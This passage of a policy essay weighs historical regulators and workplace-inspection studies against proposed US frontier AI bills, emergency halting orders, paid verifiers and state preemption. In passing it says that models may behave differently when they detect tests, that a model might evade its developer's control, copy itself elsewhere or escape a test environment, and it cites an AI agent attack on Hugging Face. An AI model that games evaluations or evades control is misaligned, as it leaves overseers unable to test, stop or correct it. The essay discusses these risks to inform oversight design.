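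The early years of the Interstate Commerce Commission are the best evidence on the other side. *The Interstate Commerce Act*, a short history of the 1887 law, describes a commission that at first ruled for the railways in most cases and granted many exemptions from the ban on charging more for shorter journeys. That record is consistent with Olney's view. But the commissioners then became tougher, until the courts stopped them. After the defeats of 1897, they wrote in their annual report that people "should no longer look to this Commission for a protection" it had no power to give. A captured agency would have had little reason to publicise its lack of power.

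The comparison is somewhat unfair to powerful agencies, because congressional committees and historians investigate capture when lives or a lot of money are at stake. A captured adviser might go unnoticed. Still, these cases offer little support for the claim that advisory years cause capture, roughly as Stigler's theory would predict.

Olney's other idea, that a weak agency calms the public and so delays a stronger one, is harder to dismiss. Nobody can know what Congress would have done about coal mines after 1910 without a Bureau of Mines. Congress took 31 years to give the bureau's inspectors the right to enter mines, which fits Olney's idea but fits indifference to miners equally well.

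### Laws without a disaster

Deaths or injuries came before the main coal laws, the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, and the aviation law of 2020. But new powers have also arrived without a disaster. Gordon, in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*, traces the railway law of 1906 to a string of court defeats, continuing abuses and President Theodore Roosevelt's repeated calls for legislation. No deaths prompted the creation of a statutory regulator for British embryo research, which followed what *The embryo as moral work object* calls "nearly a decade of political turmoil". The EU's powers over AI developers took effect on a scheduled date.

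Farmers and shippers supported the railway laws, and scientists supported the embryo laws, without needing an accident to prompt them. But the absence of a crisis didn't guarantee careful drafting. Gordon points out that the Hepburn Act set no standards for judging whether a rate was reasonable, which left the courts to apply their own.

A disaster may also not lead lawmakers to grant the power that would have prevented it. After the 1969 collision over Indiana, two decades passed before airliners had to carry a warning system. More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress is still only considering frontier AI bills, though this is a weak test because the attack injured nobody.

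### Inspections with and without penalties

The histories are least helpful on whether requiring information matters more than imposing penalties, because agencies often gained inspectors and sanctions together. Recipients carry out most of the NTSB's recommendations without any threat of a fine. Mine owners ignored nearly two-thirds of what federal inspectors recommended in the 1940s, although Lewis-Beck and Alford credited the 1941 law with saving lives. Research on ordinary workplaces can be more informative on this question because it compares hundreds or thousands of sites.

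Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to a House subcommittee, reports a study by Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson that compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or closures. They measured injuries using insurance claims instead of firms' accident logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can increase recorded injuries even as workplaces become safer.

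Random selection matters because many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. But the researchers did not know which firms had been eligible for random selection but not chosen, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. For this reason, a U.S. Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated the evidence as moderate.

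The same team later studied a federal inspection programme that held a real lottery, using records from 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, so the estimated effect of an actual inspection was

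$$\frac{3}{0.8} = 3.75 \text{ percent}$$

This estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It may also be a little low, because inspectors later visited 24 percent of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery. I would still give it more weight than the California figure, because the sample was much larger and the comparison was fairer.

Both agencies could fine the firms they visited, so neither study measures the effect of inspection alone. Levine suggests that a firm might improve because it has to fix a violation, because the inspector tells it something useful, or because the visit makes managers think about safety. A body that can only inspect could still inform managers and draw their attention to safety, but it would lose much of the pressure to fix violations. It should expect only part of an effect that is already fairly small, and how large a part is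 unknown.

Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, found that a federal inspection ending in a penalty reduced injuries that caused lost workdays by about 19 percent in 1979–85 and 11 percent in 1987–91. In 1992–98 the effect was 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier version of the paper, Gray and Mendeloff (2002), *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, found no significant effect in any period from inspections without a penalty.

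The comparison is weaker evidence against a body that cannot punish than it looks, because penalties and serious violations coincided in 95 to 99 percent of cases. The fines may have made factories safer, or it may have been enough that an inspector found a serious problem and told the manager, which an adviser could also do. Also, many inspectors who imposed no penalty in the early 1980s had hardly inspected the factory, because they had only read its injury records and left.

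Visits that followed a worker's complaint relied less on penalties to be effective than visits the agency scheduled itself. This offers some support for whistleblower channels, since an employee's knowledge of where the problem is may partly make up for the lack of a fine.

Gray and Mendeloff could not explain why the effect of penalties faded. One possible reason they considered was that most of the safety standards dated from the 1960s or earlier and no longer suited the machinery. They found only weak support for this, but AI standards would become outdated much faster.

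*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an environmental regulator in India that doubled the rate of inspections at some industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When officials chose where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Using a model based on the experiment, the paper estimates that the chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

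Knowing where to look is therefore valuable, and a regulator that can inspect but not punish could learn this. But these officials had strict pollution rules to enforce, and finding the worst polluter achieves less if nobody can make it stop. Their information about pollution was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. This supports using information powers to make enforcement work, but does not show that they can replace it.

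Washington State is a closer comparison with an adviser, because employers there can ask for a voluntary safety consultation. The state department that provides these consultations also carries out compulsory inspections, and Foley (2025) compared the two for the department in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*. Across five years of results, the rate of injury claims at factories and other fixed workplaces fell by an average of 21.3 percent after a consultation and 21.8 percent after an inspection, compared with 1.2 percent at workplaces that had neither. In industries such as construction and transport, where the work moves around, the rate fell by 6.8 percent after inspections but rose by 13.8 percent after consultations.

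The result for fixed workplaces is the most favorable to advisers in this research, but it is shaky. Only 101 firms in the latest year's sample had a consultation. Employers usually request consultations, so many of these firms may have been planning to improve anyway. Similarly, the AI developers most willing to give testers access to a model may be the most careful ones. *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims* (Foley, Fan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis of ten years of Washington data, found that inspections reduced claims for lost working time by only 4 percent. When inspectors cited a firm for breaking the rules, claims other than those for strains and similar injuries fell by 20 percent.

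Researchers disagree about fines. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied pollution enforcement and found that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect, while an extra fine had a much larger effect than an extra inspection. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies of occupational health and safety enforcement and found strong evidence that several policies reduce injuries or increase compliance. According to OHS Canada, Tompa counted orders to fix a problem as penalties and concluded that these orders alone made workplaces safer.

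*Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a Cochrane review of 23 studies available by January 2013, concludes more cautiously that inspections probably reduce injuries in the long term but that the effect of fines is uncertain. It rates the evidence as low to very low quality. It found no usable studies of warnings, prosecutions or closures, so the strongest enforcement powers remain almost untested.

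The evidence fits the view that inspectors need some way to enforce their demands, and that an order to fix a problem may sometimes do as much as a fine. It does not establish that the power to require information matters more than penalties.

### Problems with learning from famous regulators

The sample is very small, with only seven completed steps from one power to the next, two of them from the same bureau. The agencies are also in the table because they are well known. Regulators tend to become well known by gaining power, so the table mostly omits advisory bodies that faded away.

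If governments created ten advisory bodies, and two gained legal powers while eight closed, someone who studied only famous regulators would find the two and might wrongly conclude that advisory bodies usually gain power. The American committee on gene experiments was winding down in 1982 and might be little known today if it had not started reviewing gene therapy. Even the Bureau of Mines eventually closed, more than 20 years after it lost its inspectors.

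Disasters also make it very hard to tell how much of any later improvement is due to the law, because they change public opinion and the law together. An explosion that leads to a mining law also frightens mine owners, who may take more care whatever the law requires. Deaths would probably fall after an exceptionally bad year anyway, as injuries do at the workplaces Levine describes.

Capture is hard to measure even with good records. The exemptions that the Interstate Commerce Commission gave railways in its first years could have been favours, caution or an honest reading of a vague law, and the rulings would look much the same in each case. Regulators' friendly attitudes towards industry are also poor evidence, since Makkai and Braithwaite found that such attitudes explained very little about how toughly nursing home inspectors behaved.

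### How frontier AI differs from mines and medicines

The inspection studies avoid some of these problems, but they cover companies very different from frontier AI developers. The California firms had an average of 34 employees. Gray and Mendeloff found that penalties had weaker effects in the largest factories, where the reduction in 1979–85 was little more than half that in factories with fewer than 100 workers. Frontier AI has a handful of very rich developers, for whom the fines in most existing laws are trivial.

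Having so few firms also has advantages for a regulator. It could keep staff at every developer permanently, as bank supervisors do at large banks, so it would not need a lottery to decide whom to visit. The problem that Duflo and colleagues studied would then be choosing which models and experiments to examine. But an order to stop one of four leading developers could disrupt a large part of the economy, whereas officials could close one dangerous coal mine without threatening the country's coal supply. Officials would know about this risk when deciding whether to stop a developer.

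Developers can also pay far more than governments. The Bureau of Mines could expand quickly once Congress funded it, but an AI regulator might have money for new posts and still be unable to fill them. Britain's institute has shown that a government can hire good people, though it may not keep them. Much of what an advisory body learns is known only by its staff, so it can lose several years of learning if they leave for the companies they test.

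AI models are harder to test without the company's help than food or drugs. Food and drug chemists could buy a medicine and analyse it without the manufacturer's consent. Anyone can test a released AI model in a similar way, but an unreleased model may exist only on the developer's own computers. To test it, officials need the developer to give them access, and may also need the developer to switch off safeguards or explain how it built the system. A legal right of access would stop a developer from refusing outright, but it would not make the developer's engineers quick or forthcoming. Even a powerful regulator would therefore have reason to stay on decent terms with them.

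The older regulators also had repeated chances to learn from disasters. After each coal mine explosion, engineers could study what had happened and legislators could try again. The first major AI disaster might be much larger, for example if a model helped someone start a pandemic. Nobody knows how likely that is, and there may be many smaller incidents first. The Hugging Face attack was one, and investigators learned a lot from it without anyone getting hurt. But OpenAI chose to give METR's investigators access, and a government that wants to learn from the next such incident would be unwise to rely on voluntary access.

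## Orders of powers proposed for frontier AI regulators

Most current proposals for regulating frontier AI would require developers to give officials information. They differ on when officials should also be able to stop a model, who should test it, and how long any other powers can wait.

### Look first, intervene later

Under Wills's plan for supervision, the legislature would grant all the powers at once, but the regulator would not use the strongest until it found a serious risk. A developer above the threshold would begin by sending regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them and sit in on internal meetings.

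This access would be especially useful for models the public never sees. Wills points out that supervisors could learn about new capabilities before a developer announced them and monitor how that developer used AI in its own work. Officials with that access might have known about OpenAI's internal research model before the attack on Hugging Face. They could also influence who gets a powerful model first, so that safety-critical institutions have time to adapt. Anthropic made that choice alone when it picked the businesses for Project Glasswing.

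In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is the hardest to establish because disclosure laws like California's, the main alternative, have had little time to show results.

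He acknowledges that, besides deferring to developers, supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily or regulate so strictly that they hold back useful inventions. Their remit might grow until it distracted them from the most serious dangers. Companies might not know how to comply, because flexible rules are harder to predict. Hackers might attack the regulator to get companies' secrets.

Models like Mythos have made the last of these risks more serious, since a regulator's files could describe the security gaps at every leading developer. The 737 MAX shows the danger of regulators deferring to companies. The FAA's managers had access, discretion and good engineers, but they used their discretion to side with Boeing. This happened in aviation, which Wills lists among the fields where supervision is well established even though companies know more than officials do.

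*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post that builds on Wills's work, argues that finance is a more useful comparison than nuclear power. Americans for Responsible Innovation also borrows from finance in a scenario about a fictional developer called Unicorn. A few weeks after Unicorn registers its safety framework, the government starts arranging to place a standing team of 10 to 12 examiners inside the company, which cannot refuse them. The Federal Reserve places examiners inside the largest banks in much the same way.

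### Compulsory testing, then a report to Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different order in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing programme to give Congress the evidence it needs to design federal oversight. The Energy Department would have to start the programme within 90 days, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

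The department would have 360 days from the law's passage to recommend a permanent system. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from a research group that worries about superintelligence, notes that the recommendation could include licensing, a new agency or nationalisation.

This is close to an advisory start, because the department would mostly test and report. But developers could not refuse to take part, so the department would not risk losing the next invitation, which is METR's worry. It would also learn about every covered developer, including those least willing to volunteer.

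The bill's weakness is that it would set a deadline for giving Congress the report but none for Congress to act on it. Unlike Britain's embryo researchers, who expected a law, AI developers might reasonably expect Congress to do nothing, as it has with this bill so far.

### The bills of December 2026

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, a day after three House members released draft text for the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has also revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but Hashim and colleagues describe large differences in what the regulator would do.

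| Bill | Who would test models | How officials could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block its release, or issue an emergency halting order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval it needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Block it as dangerous |

The main legal difference is whether developers must wait for approval before release. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until officials approved it, much as a drug company must wait for FDA approval. Officials with doubts could keep asking for better evidence, as Frances Kelsey did at the FDA. Under a law that only lets officials block dangerous models, a developer can release a model unless officials act in time. This makes it more important that officials find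 problems quickly, but it also stops a slow or understaffed regulator from holding up every release.

The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use and before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which could have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI without a regulator acting first.

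The bill also goes further than any other by regulating the pace of development. The testing centre could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Officials would need a reliable way to measure capability growth, which is much harder than checking whether a company filed a report on time.

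By contrast, the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. This makes it easier to start, because verifiers could begin work before officials settled what counts as safe. It also leaves developers and verifiers more room to decide that for themselves.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and its one Republican backer is Celeste Maloy. The first version of Trahan's bill had more Republican support, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

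### How an emergency order would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

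If a verifier concludes on 1 March that a model could help attackers shut down a power grid, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, by 4 March. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 4 March, it lapses after 45 days, on 18 April. To keep the model offline after that, the Secretary needs a written finding and a final order, which lasts another 90 days, until 17 July. Any renewal needs a fresh finding.

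The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Each order must explain what the developer has to do to get it lifted, and Congress receives a copy. A developer that defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. The July bill would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June restrictions, since the department could have justified them as export controls. A law meant to end improvised orders would have to deal with the overlap between export controls and emergency powers over catastrophic risk.

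An order also achieves nothing if the developer cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off models on its own computers within hours. A model that had copied itself elsewhere might be much harder to stop, and a developer could not recall a model it had published for anyone to download.

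### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

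The reaction was hostile. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also feared that passing it could use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent a stronger law later. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it also promised changes.

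Part of Hashim's complaint also applies to the July FRONTIER Act. Its emergency power used almost the same figures for deaths and damage as Anthropic's draft, and the Act ruled out other federal ways of dealing with imminent catastrophes. The two proposals differed more in how they treated evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would have had officials license and oversee them, whereas Anthropic's draft had them register.

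Hashim's fear about timing is that a weak law would satisfy the public, which is what Olney hoped for on the railways' behalf. A company that expects some law to pass has a reason to offer a mild one first. Anthropic may still be sincere, since it may believe that a narrow power is the only kind Congress would pass or officials would use well.

### Eighteen months is five doublings

METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a way to judge the 18 months that would pass before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Over 18 months, that trend would multiply it by

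$$2^{18/3.6} = 2^5 = 32$$

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 32 gives 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The same calculation can be used to compare other deadlines in the proposals.

| Delay | Where it appears | Growth in time horizon if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Provisional emergency order, July FRONTIER Act | 1.3 times |
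| 180 days | Deadline for writing the first rules, July FRONTIER Act | 3 times |
| 360 days | Recommendation to Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 10 times |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI Act | 32 times |

The trend may not hold. If doubling took twice as long, growth over 18 months would be less than sixfold. Growth could also speed up, particularly if AI does more of the work of building AI.

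A time horizon 32 times as long also doesn't mean 32 times the risk. METR tests mostly software tasks, and a model that fails half the time may be of little use to someone planning an attack that has to work the first time. Harm also depends on who can use the model, how good its safeguards are, and how well defenders use their own models. Risk might barely change for a year and then jump when models gain one particular dangerous capability.

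The calculation does show that officials would be writing rules for models very different from those they had tested. That is an argument against both a long delay and detailed rules. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act today, a standard officials wrote in the first month could be badly out of date before any company had to obey it. A requirement that companies admit evaluators and answer their questions would stay useful much longer, because it doesn't depend on what the models can do.

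The delay is also harder to justify for some parts of the bill than for others. The government needs time to hire evaluators and get them security clearances, and to research good safety standards, but incident reporting could begin with just an email address. Until the other measures started, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no government evaluators to help decide which one. If the limits on the pace of AI development were delayed 18 months, companies could automate much of their research before the limits applied.

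### The argument for waiting

There are good reasons to be cautious about giving a regulator powers early. The Tony Blair Institute observed that safety standards and the science of AI risk were still immature, so people disagreed about whether to create a new regulator soon or leave it to a later bill. It suggested that ministers might hold interim powers in the meantime. It also wanted a clear timetable for the later bill, and British developers still do not have that timetable.

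A premature rule can do more harm than no rule. Companies build their safety work around what the law measures and may neglect the rest. Once they have paid to comply, they also have a reason to defend the rule against something better. If the law requires approval before release, a cautious official can delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. Hospitals, researchers and people defending computer networks would all be worse off because of the delay, though few of them would know it.

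The June restrictions on Anthropic are another reason to be wary of giving politicians interim powers. Giving the same officials clearer legal authority would solve the legal problem but would not make them better informed.

However, these arguments are strongest against licensing and detailed standards, which require officials to know what a safe model looks like. Officials would learn this through inspections and incident reports, so the arguments are much weaker against those powers. Wills wrote that many of the most serious risks were still speculative, and he treated this as a reason to gather information first and hold back on rigid rules.

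In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock also argue for building capacity early. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, they write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". A government that discovers a grave danger but has no inspectors has to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down. The argument partly assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, which seems more plausible now than it would have a few years ago.

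### Choosing the trigger

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to understand and the hardest to dispute in court. The EU's powers over frontier models took effect on the date set by law. But a fixed date applies whether or not the regulator is ready, and however fast the technology has moved. Congress could make it more likely that the regulator is ready by requiring it to report on its staffing six months beforehand, while there is still time to find more money.

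A capability threshold would give the regulator a power once models could do something specific, such as carrying out a complex attack on a computer network without human help. This tracks the danger more closely than a fixed date does, but someone has to test the models and report when one passes. A developer running its own test has a reason to stop just short of showing that its model has passed. Models can also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. A capability threshold therefore depends on the regulator already having powers to obtain information.

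The July FRONTIER Act avoided some of these difficulties by using size thresholds. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and put the heaviest duties on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds by rule, which would spare small companies as computing became cheaper. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the regulator would need new legislation to cover a dangerous model built with less computing power.

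The third kind of trigger is an incident. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, asks what evidence would set off a shutdown, who could order it and whether anyone had tested the procedure. The Hugging Face attack shows why the wording of a trigger matters. It killed nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion in damage. Under the July bill, officials would have had to argue that agents able to break into one company posed an impending risk of something much worse. They might well have been right, but they would have had to make that forecast within days, and lawyers would have been ready to challenge it.

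Legislators could set a lower bar for milder powers. If a model escaped from a test environment, officials might automatically gain the right to enter premises and examine records, but they could shut the model down only after a finding of imminent catastrophe. Officials could then investigate without first proving that a disaster was coming, and the investigation would leave them much better able to judge whether one was imminent.

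### Powers that expire

Expiry dates suit emergency orders because they make officials keep justifying a restriction. A 45-day limit would at least have let Anthropic plan in June, and it would have given officials a deadline for producing evidence.

An expiry date for the regulator itself is riskier. It would make Congress review a law it wrote when it knew little about the technology, and might persuade sceptics to accept strong powers for a trial period. But companies could put off expensive safety work in the hope that the law would lapse, as the 1947 coal mine law did after a year, and skilled people might hesitate to join an agency that could close in a few years. If Congress wants a review, it could require a vote by a certain date and keep the powers in force until it votes to remove them.

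### Verifiers with about five customers

Independent verification organisations would let a regulator start before it had hired many experts of its own. Supporters also think these organisations would keep up better with the technology. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for results.

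Competition among verifiers will reward whatever developers prefer, whether or not it is good for them. A developer may want a thorough verifier because it fears a disaster, or a quick and lenient one because it fears a delay. The market would also be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, counts roughly five frontier developers. If each hired one verifier, a verifier that lost a single client would lose about a fifth of the market.

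The same critique suggests that with so few companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. That is a good point, and the SAFE AI Act relies on government testing. Private verifiers would make more sense if the law covered dozens of companies, or if the government could not pay enough to hire testers.

The July FRONTIER Act had some safeguards. Officials would license the verifiers, who could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. But verifiers still had a lot of room to be lenient, because they had to judge whether a developer had done enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could disagree widely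 about that, so it would be very hard to prove that a verifier had gone easy on a client.

The rule that verifiers must report an imminent danger within 72 hours has a similar weakness. The 72 hours start when the verifier decides the danger exists, and a verifier that is afraid of losing a client can put off deciding. Anthropic's draft and the Illinois law both make payment independent of results, but the verifier would still have an incentive to delay, because the developer could hire someone else the next year.

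A regulator could remove much of that incentive by choosing the verifier for each developer and paying it from a fee that all developers share. It could also repeat a few assessments itself, without saying which, and withdraw the licence of a verifier that missed obvious problems. Developers could no longer reward leniency, though verifiers might still hope for other work from them. The regulator would need good testers of its own to repeat assessments, so hiring verifiers would reduce its need for expertise but not remove it.

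### Paying for the examiners

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the strength of a requirement for testing before release would depend on how well the testing centre could keep up with releases. A staff shortage could lead officials to approve models without careful checks, making the requirement meaningless, or it could turn the requirement into an unplanned moratorium.

The Unicorn scenario allows a rough estimate of staffing and cost. Unicorn is the twelfth company to enter the system and gets an embedded team because it entered early. Twelve teams of 10 to 12 people would need 120 to 144 examiners, about as many people as work in the whole of the EU's AI Office. At an assumed $300,000 a year per examiner, the teams would cost $36 million to $43 million a year, excluding computing power. That is around four times what Congress now gives the testing centre. With five companies,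 the cost would be $15 million to $18 million.

These sums are small for the federal government and tiny for the developers, who could cover them through fees. But fees could make the regulator depend on the companies it judges, a criticism critics made of the FDA and Britain's embryo authority. A fixed levy is safer than a charge for each approval because the regulator doesn't lose income when it refuses one.

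Pay is a harder problem. Embedded examiners would have plenty of the authority that Wills hopes will help make up for lower salaries, but they would also be the people developers most wanted to hire, because they would know how the regulator makes decisions and what competitors are doing.

A long ban on joining a developer afterwards would protect those secrets, but would probably put off many of the people a regulator needs. Evidence from Australian nursing homes also suggests that inspectors' career histories are only weakly related to how toughly they enforce rules, which weakens the case for a broad ban. Narrower limits would put off fewer recruits. The regulator could keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and move examiners between companies before they became too attached to one. It could also take examiners off a developer's models the day they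 opened job talks with that developer.

### Overriding the states too early

Many companies want one national law to replace different state laws. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On METR's trend, three years is ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, though the trend is not reliable that far out. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override, as written, made the draft worse than nothing.

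Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the override in July. The new version would have barred states from placing new duties on developers covering independent audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still have regulated how people use AI, which the Foundation for American Innovation counted in the bill's favour. The override would probably have blocked the outside oversight in Governor Newsom's plan for California, though perhaps not the shutdown power.

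A Senate draft in September also combined an override of state laws with a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But as of December, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, and Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

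Companies have a fair complaint about duplicate rules, but a federal override of state laws can leave a gap if it starts before the federal system does. Suppose a federal law replaced the state laws on 1 January and gave officials 180 days to write the first rules. Until the end of June, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement and no federal verifier would have a licence. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and a lawsuit over the rules could make the gap much longer. With an 18-month delay like the SAFE AI Act's, the gap would last for five of METR's doublings even if everyone met their deadlines.

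Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one takes effect. Illinois's audits would end only once licensed federal verifiers had started work. New York's 72-hour reports would end only once a federal office was receiving its own reports. Companies that wanted a single set of rules would then have a reason to help the federal regulator get started.
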